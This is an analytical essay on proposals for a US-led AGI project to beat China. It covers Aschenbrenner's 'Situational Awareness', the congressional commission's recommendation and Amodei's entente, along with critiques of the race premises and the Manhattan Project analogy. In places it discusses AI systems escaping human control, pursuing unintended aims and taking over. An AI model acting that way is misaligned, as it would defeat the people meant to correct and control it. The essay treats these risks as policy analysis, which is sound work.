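# Critiques of proposals for a US-led AGI project to beat China

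## The proposals and the argument they share

Since 2024, a number of people in and around the American AI industry have argued that the United States, alone or with its allies, must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. Some want a national effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. Others want a coalition of democracies that outpaces China and denies it the means to catch up. The leading advocates want to move fast even though they consider AGI extremely dangerous and believe it could escape human control. Many of their critics share that fear and oppose a race because of it.

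Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the military claims concern superintelligence, which the advocates expect to follow AGI through an intelligence explosion, in which AGI systems take over AI research and improve their successors much faster than people could. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them. Alignment research tries to prevent that by giving systems the aims their developers want. Export controls are the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

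### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its supervisors, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. By his own account, relayed in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he had sent the board a memo about poor security. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) traced his roots to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into AI risk. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

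Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in what he calls effective compute. By Dubach's account, larger training runs add about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add another half. Aschenbrenner also counts gains from what he calls unhobbling, such as getting a model to reason step by step. By 2027, the projected total is roughly five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He equates that with the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts superintelligence about a year after AGI.

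In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a lead in this technology could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He argues this could hold even against nuclear powers, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

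He grants that the best Chinese labs in 2024 were at most level with the second tier of American ones. But China could already make chips that he considered good enough for AI, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. And American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the algorithms or the model weights.

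Aschenbrenner most fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. He argues that robot forces would never refuse, that AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, and that a regime with both might never fall. He writes that he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and bases his case on its record, including the camps in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong.

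In the chapter, he also argues that safety depends on winning. During the intelligence explosion, developers may need to stop for six months or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a two-month lead would be too short. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control lasted because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. If a few months of secret work could bring total dominance, the incentive to cheat would be too strong. He would offer China a deal later, once an American win is certain, in which the US promises noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China accepts nonproliferation and safety rules.

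### The Project

Aschenbrenner calls the institution that would do all this *The Project*, and he presents it first as a prediction. He thinks that once officials understand what superintelligence is, they will not leave it to a startup. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI helping novices make bioweapons, or after officials discover that Chinese agents have infiltrated a lab. His precedent is March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028.

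The government would control the project but might not own it. He says this need not be literal nationalization and expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the large cloud companies, the AI labs and the state in a joint venture based on defense contracts or similar means. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The state would secure the weights and algorithmic secrets and physically guard the data centers. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, since Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing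 went from building bombers to building the 707.

The plan also includes two groups of foreign countries. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool resources with the United States, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. A wider group, which could include non-democracies, would receive peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects.

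Beating China is only part of Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting the state in charge. He compares a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence to a private citizen with a nuclear arsenal, and he doubts that rival companies could agree to spend a lead on safety. He also has little faith in the government's competence. He says his main claim is descriptive, but in the same chapter he advocates for the Project, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start seems better. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that telling the story as one of national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

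### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later, the idea gained official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The first key recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

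The Commission accompanies that sentence with two specific steps. Congress would authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority class for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither step concerns safety or puts the labs under government command, so the proposal is closer to a very large procurement program than to Los Alamos. All 12 members voted for the report, but they were approving 32 recommendations together, and the Commission can only advise.

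Its definition of AGI is ambiguous. The systems are to be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which describes AGI, but they also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. A legislator could not tell from this which of the two the program was meant to produce, or when it would have succeeded.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project. It credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream and cites the Commission as evidence that calls for a project were growing. It treats security as the main reason for government involvement and asserts that the CCP has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

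### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and development, and its pages on peace and governance are a good deal darker. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy by its nature, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. (He avoids the term AGI as imprecise and overhyped. His own image is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".)

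Amodei's "current guess" at the best method is what he calls an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that support its strategy (the carrot). As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei allows that the lead might be temporary, but if all goes well, it would become an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. In a footnote, he credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research organization, which he says lays out roughly the same strategy.

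Amodei restated the case in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced as a sequel. He is more frightened in this essay and attaches more conditions to his case. He puts the CCP first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He says he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He argues that each generation of AI can help build the next, so a leader's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a state that had such AI. His first remedy is to sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centers. He estimates that China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips and that the critical period will very likely fall within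 those years.

Democracies are second on his list of dangers. AI tools need few people to operate them, so a government could use them without relying on soldiers and officials who might refuse. He would therefore rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and approach fully autonomous weapons with great caution. He also lists AI companies as a danger. He is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for bioweapons, which dictators also fear, but he wants a global taboo on the worst uses of AI by governments. By late 2026 he was also calling for slower AI development.

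### The argument in five premises

Put together, the proposals rest on something like this:

1. The first country to reach AGI, and the superintelligence that soon follows, gains a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to overcome all rivals.
2. China is racing for AGI, or soon will be, and could win.
3. A Chinese win would be far worse than an American one.
4. A clear American lead leaves room to make the technology safe, and a close race does not.
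5. No reliable agreement to hold back is available.

Therefore the United States should race, through a national project or an alliance of democracies.

The phrase in premise 1 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing seldom use it. Aschenbrenner writes of a decisive economic and military advantage, and Amodei of "robust military superiority". Superiority is the weaker idea, because a state can have it and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. But the argument needs something close to Bostrom's meaning, because if second place were merely uncomfortable, avoiding it would hardly justify the dangers of a race.

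Racing lowers the chance of a Chinese win, but it may raise the chance of losing control of the technology. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the first effect outweighs the second. Premise 4, that a lead is good for safety as well as for power, is meant to settle this, but it can do so only if researchers can solve alignment in the time the lead gives them. Aschenbrenner thinks they probably can. Dubach argues that if they can't, the Project would give unprecedented military capability to a chain of command that could not reliably control it.

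The proposals make the argument in different forms. Amodei wants private AI companies to cooperate closely with democratic governments, without a government takeover, so a firm like Anthropic would stay private and supply its models to defense and intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner finds it absurd to leave superintelligence under the command of a chief executive. He worries most about Chinese theft and would lock down the labs, while Amodei regards chips as the bottleneck and would cut off China's supply. Aschenbrenner trusts American checks and balances because they have lasted two centuries, but Amodei observed in 2026 that some democratic safeguards were already eroding. The claim that a lead buys time for safety is central to Aschenbrenner's argument but absent from Amodei's 2024 case for the entente, which is about keeping autocracies from setting the terms. The Commission's recommendation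 states a goal but gives little reasoning about AGI.

### Where the critics aim

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* disputes premise 1, arguing that either country is unlikely to develop and keep a lead big enough to impose its values for long. Some China analysts dispute premise 2 because they doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. The sharpest criticism of premise 3 comes from the left. Current Affairs, an American magazine, criticizes Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies as simplistic, and objects to arming a US military that answers to the current president.

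Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, disputes premise 4. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both countries lose if either one builds it. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that such systems could take over, and differ only in predicting that humans will keep control. He also rejects premise 5, at least in its bleak form. He expects the US and China to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and to coordinate afterward. A commenter on the essay thought the main disagreement was instead over whether loss of control is likelier and worse than permanent authoritarian rule. That disagreement explains much of why people who agree about the technology take opposite sides.

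Other critics focus less on the premises than on who benefits when people believe them. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) describes the contest with China as a convenient excuse for the tech industry to avoid regulation.

### What had become of the Project by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money have held up much better than his politics. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's judgment that several had come true by November, including AI spending on the scale of the US defense budget and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. His 2024 essays predicted superintelligence by 2030, but his latest letter to investors in the fund he now runs expects it in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

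Dubach, whose evidence runs to May 2026, found no merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AGI together. The Trump administration had also loosened export controls. It scrapped a broad chip-export rule in May 2025, announced that December that Nvidia could sell a powerful class of chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The nearest thing to the Project was the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that used the language of the Manhattan Project and put the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on AI for science. Defense contracting had also grown, and included a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic.

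Dubach scores Aschenbrenner's prediction against full nationalization, but Aschenbrenner described a looser joint venture. That had not formed by then either. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so the prediction could still prove correct. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time in October 2026 and commissioned a report on AI risks. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, advocates outright nationalization for quite different reasons. He wants the American left to expropriate the AI companies, and one of his complaints is that they are embedding themselves in the security state.

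## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The second premise of the race argument is that China is racing to build AGI, or soon will be, and could win. It involves claims about what the Chinese leadership intends, what Chinese AI companies intend, and what either could achieve.

Aschenbrenner's claim that China will race to build AGI was a forecast. In a passage that the political writer Richard Hanania quotes in a review of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says Americans should plan on facing an all-out Chinese effort, because soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar data centers would make the CCP notice how much falling behind could harm it. Evidence that Beijing was not racing in 2024 therefore doesn't refute him. A fairer test is what Beijing did over the next two years, while AI spending and capability grew roughly as he had predicted.

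### What Beijing wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, made the best-known case against the premise that China is racing to build AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

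In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, though they do not deny that China competes in AI. In their account, most of the advisers those leaders listen to doubt that AGI is close, and regard today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership wants AI to bring growth and a way out of an economic model that depends on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a real race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

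The official documents mostly support this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's fullest blueprint for AI. The initiative aims to bring AI applications into every industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore" ways to develop it.

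Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest idea. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate between an imaginary believer and skeptic, traces official uses of the term. The Politburo used it in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. An article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, then explained that it meant systems able to do many tasks, as opposed to specialized ones. When the industry ministry offered funding for "AGI", it listed the subject alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects aimed at data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

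Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), thinks the Chinese term translated as "AGI" can no longer be just another name for general-purpose large models, because the new Five-Year Plan lists the two separately. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, however, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Being AGI-pilled means believing that AGI is coming within years and will change everything.

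China's spending and use of chips are better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than the words it uses. According to ChinaTalk, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters as large as the biggest American ones, but its companies and local governments scattered them across small sites and left many underused. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, which also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Planned spending on Stargate, an American project to build computing power for AGI, was $100 billion a year.

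Beijing can concentrate resources when it wants to. In House committee testimony titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution specialist on Chinese technology, says that China does have a program resembling the Manhattan Project, aimed at making the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and toolmakers, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls. Chips are useful for almost everything, including AGI, so the program doesn't show what Beijing plans to do with them. It does suggest that Beijing has chosen not to mount a similar effort on AGI.

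Some newer evidence points the other way. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to operate among people and physical things, not only process data, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Qian also finds that the Five-Year Plan's priorities closely follow how China's AGI-minded scientists had been describing their work. In mid-November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human ones and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

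The *Qiushi* article is a warning, so it is hard to read as evidence of a race. But it shows that an idea central to Aschenbrenner's forecast has reached the party's main journal of doctrine. A leadership that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might hold back, or it might decide that it can't let the United States get there alone. China may be unwilling to stop even though it isn't racing. The article did not call for slowing down, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that two months before the article, China's minister of state security listed six risks from AI, including one to the regime itself, while Beijing rejected American appeals for a slower pace.

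A secret project is also possible. ChinaTalk's believer suspects that Beijing plays down its ambitions to avoid alarming Washington. A very large project would be hard to hide, because China is short of advanced chips and the project would have to take them from companies that want them. But a project of 100,000 chips might escape notice, since China's stock grew by a million in one year, and public documents can't rule one out.

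### What Chinese companies want

Several heads of China's leading labs say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, calls it "our destination". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie has described research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, gives an economic reason. He says wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do 80 percent of what people do would create the world's largest industry. Baidu's Robin Li is skeptical and says nobody yet knows how to reach that level of intelligence.

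Critics answer that Chinese companies are spending too little to be racing to build AGI. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. Chan compares that with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone, which averages about nine times Alibaba's annual spending for each company. These figures are good evidence of what Chinese companies can afford but weaker evidence of what they want, because they have less capital to draw on and American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

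Scarcity has pushed Chinese firms into other kinds of competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 commentary, attributes this to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. In the testimony, Chan lists the races as efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. Chinese firms release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone may download and adapt. These models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Unitree, a robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It is less certain whether all this puts China ahead in using AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

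Many Chinese researchers also mean a different kind of system by AGI. The leading American labs expect AI to automate programming and research, and so to improve itself mainly through software. Qian describes a Chinese alternative with more stages. A model first learns from images and sound as well as text. It then builds a "world model", which lets it predict the physical results of an action before taking it. Finally, a robot acts, and the results go back into training. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, considers the robot stage crucial. Each cycle would take much longer than in the American approach, and the process relies more on factories, where China is strong, than on chips, where China is weak. Qian suspects this is partly why the theory is popular.

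Chinese labs are using AI to develop AI, as well as working on the slow route. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days by itself. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as a purely commercial firm, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, but Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating programmers makes commercial sense whatever a lab believes about AGI, and a lab that does it for commercial reasons is still on the path that American labs expect to lead to an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, Chinese labs were discussing the idea openly. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that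 Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on meetings around China's main AI conference, says Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a godlike system, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This is less reassuring than it looks, because AGI means roughly the same thing in the American argument. The two sides differ mainly over superintelligence. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AGI but don't expect it to lead to what Americans think will follow. If the Americans are right, a company could reach superintelligence without having aimed for it.

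DeepSeek, China's most important AI lab, may also be becoming less independent of the state. According to Asia Society, it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation depends on an expectation that the state will support it. If that is right, Beijing could build a national AGI project around DeepSeek, though these ties don't amount to one.

The critics have good grounds for saying that the Chinese state has not launched a race to AGI, but they go too far if they conclude that nobody in China is trying to build it.

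### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 depend on whether one compares models or the computers that train them.

The gap between Chinese and American models is small, and it shrank for most of the year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, showing that Chinese models scored 10 to 15 percent below American ones on average over the previous year, 9 percent below in May 2026 and 6 percent below in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, but it was published by China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result.

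Percentages like these can mislead because the gap between models shrinks as the best ones approach the top score on a test, even if the follower is as many months behind as before. Estimates in months are more informative. A Mozilla report, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a lag of four months for China's open-weight models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned at the end of November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. All these comparisons use models that companies have released, so they don't cover unreleased ones.

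A lead of four to nine months is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

The United States has far more computing power than China. Chan testified in April 2026 that American data centers were reaching a gigawatt of power and using hundreds of thousands of AI chips, a scale that Chinese companies, especially startups, could not match. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest came down to computing power and a race to AGI. China lags because its chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They use older equipment instead, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

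Chan lists several ways Chinese labs have stayed close with far fewer resources, including more efficient designs, smuggled chips, rented computers in other countries, and distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026, US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told *Fortune* that this was not the only explanation for how the labs have kept up. Chan agrees, and points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognize.

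Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, because it requires a better model to learn from. China's ability to stay only a few months behind is therefore only weak evidence that it could pull ahead. Computing power would also matter more if AI took over AI research, since the country with more chips could run more artificial researchers. Many American analysts expect the US lead to grow quickly at that point.

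However, the later AGI arrives, the better China's chance of reaching it first. China has built as much new generating capacity in four years as the entire US grid contains, and Chan expects export controls to slow its AI now but speed up its chip industry later. Chinese firms supplied nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 percent or more of that market before 2023. This is a problem for advocates of a US-led project, most of whom expect AGI within a few years, when China is least likely to overtake the United States by its own efforts. The remaining worry is theft, which the United States could address by securing its labs, without racing.

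### How an American project could start the race

Critics also argue that acting on the premise could make it true. The sequence they fear goes roughly like this:

1. American leaders decide that AI is above all a military contest with China, and announce a project to win it.
2. Chinese leaders, who had seen AI mainly as an economic tool, conclude that the United States is preparing to dominate them, or simply that AGI must be worth having.
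3. They pool the country's chips, fund a crash program and tell their labs to stop publishing.
4. American officials take this as proof that China was racing all along.
5. Both governments speed up, and anyone who proposes slowing down appears to be conceding defeat.

The second step can happen through fear or imitation. Fear produces what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparation for attack. Rendall and colleagues have this in mind when they write that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

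Hanania's 2024 version is about imitation. He argues that modern China has taken many of its biggest ideas from the West, including communism, the post-Mao market reforms, and the one-child policy, which grew out of Western alarm about overpopulation. He borrows a distinction from political science between a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out what would serve their goals, and a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what their peers are doing. He thinks most governments follow the second most of the time, while Aschenbrenner assumes that Beijing follows the first.

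Hanania's test case is biotechnology. China is stricter about human genetic engineering than the United States, though some American enthusiasts predicted that China, without Christian or progressive scruples, would breed a generation of super-intelligent children. When the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania argues that China's government didn't treat human genetics as a route to national power because no other government did. He thinks China would probably have started if Western governments had spent twenty years discussing it as a security matter.

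When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the problem, Aschenbrenner acknowledged a difficult tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania thinks Xi Jinping doesn't need to read the essays, because Beijing copies Washington and will adopt their view of AI if Washington does. He also argues that a China focused on AI makes things worse either way, since the United States gains a serious competitor if alignment is easy and loses the option of slowing down alone if it is hard. He advised securing the labs quietly, without presenting it as a matter of national security.

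Events since then give the objection mixed support. The strongest support comes from semiconductors. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan dates the all-out effort to two rounds of American restrictions, first the Trump administration's measures against Huawei and then the Biden administration's export controls of 2022 and 2023. These restrictions frightened Beijing into a national program, much as the critics would predict. A smaller example is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance and was released in the summer of 2025, while a conference was under way in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

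American talk of a race has alone influenced China less than Hanania feared. The Commission called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, and American politicians and companies have spoken of a race almost constantly since, often because it helps them in Washington. Sixteen months after the Commission's report, Beijing promised to "explore" AGI in a five-year plan. If China copied American thinking as readily as Hanania supposes, it should have gone further by then. Qian traces the growing interest in AGI to Chinese scientists and the shortage of chips, which suggests that Beijing may decide to pursue AGI without American prompting.

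The best reply to the prophecy objection is that if American systems begin to do the work of whole professions, Chinese leaders will notice, whatever anyone in Washington has said. Keeping quiet could at most have delayed this, and by late 2026 it was too late. The objection still has force against a real national project, though, because chip restrictions produced a response that years of rhetoric did not, and a government program to reach superintelligence first would look far more threatening than those restrictions.

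### The German bomb

The original Manhattan Project began with a similar premise. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, and controlled the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and noting that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos had gone there because they believed Hitler would otherwise get the bomb first.

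Germany had only a small nuclear program. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That summer, while the US Army was setting up the Manhattan Project, the armaments minister Albert Speer met Heisenberg and decided there was no reason for a crash effort. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies learned how little progress Germany had made only in November 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

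Critics of an AGI race can find a good deal of support in this history. Germany had dropped out of the race to build a bomb before the Americans properly started. When the Americans found out, they changed almost nothing, because the project had its own momentum by then and Japan was another possible target. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined out of fear of a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He is the only scientist known to have quit on moral grounds before the bomb was finished.

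The history also shows how a project can create the rival it was meant to forestall. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union began a small program that year, turned it into a crash program after Hiroshima, and tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. This is also a problem for Hanania's advice, because Flyorov inferred the secret from the silence. It partly supports Aschenbrenner, because Stalin started a modest effort in response to warnings and intelligence, but made it a priority after he saw that the weapon worked.

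Advocates of racing can fairly reply that in 1939 nobody outside Germany could know its nuclear program would stall, and that if the fear had been correct, ignoring it would have left Hitler with nuclear weapons. A government may reasonably guard against a danger that never arrives. But the Allies had to guess about a closed country at war, whereas China's labs publish papers and release model weights, and foreign researchers talk to the people who run them. Washington can therefore check whether China is racing to build AGI far better than Roosevelt could check on Germany's program, and it can keep checking.

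ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to pool chips and money and change how they talk in public. Rendall and colleagues would look for the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, but did not yet see them in October 2026. There are a few early signs. The state owns part of DeepSeek, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. However, DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights, which would be strange if its models were meant as weapons.

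## Whether the first to AGI would dominate the rest

If one country reaches AGI first, whether or not the other was racing, the race argument depends on its first premise, that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage.

### What would make an advantage decisive

To meet Bostrom's demanding standard of complete world domination, a country must be so strong that nobody could stop it from taking over, whether or not it tried. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe such a country as able to use its AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Its advantage would have to hold against several nuclear powers at once.

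Most of what people call an AI lead falls far short of dominance. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot topped an American coding leaderboard, with no visible effect on the balance of power. An economic lead buys influence and weapons, but the United States has had the world's largest economy for over a century and cannot dictate to China. An ordinary military edge makes a war easier to win, but a weaker state can still deter an attack by threatening heavy losses, as North Korea does.

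*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that an AI could give a superpower this kind of advantage, and that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort. A person can accept the first and doubt the second. The essay also asks what moral wrongs domination would involve, using the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently driven off every attempt at contact. India could easily take the island if it were willing to kill people. The example shows that scruples can restrain a stronger power, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears a government with fewer scruples.

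Wars since 1945 offer better evidence. Most have been limited wars, in which a state commits a fraction of its resources to a political aim, and the side with better technology has often failed to win. The United States spent $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan, a country with less than a thousandth of its GDP, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. America could probably have won a total war there, but it was never willing to accept the casualties and political damage. This is evidence against the view that better technology automatically brings obedience. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, because he imagines a weapon that disarms a rival almost without casualties and so avoids most of that harm.

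### The steps from AGI to domination

Advocates usually have something like this in mind:

1. AI takes over most AI research, and each generation builds a better successor faster.
2. The country that gets there first pulls away, so that a lead of months on the calendar becomes years of technical progress.
3. It turns that progress into weapons or cyberattacks that no rival can answer.
4. It uses or threatens to use them before anyone catches up, and keeps control of its own AI throughout.

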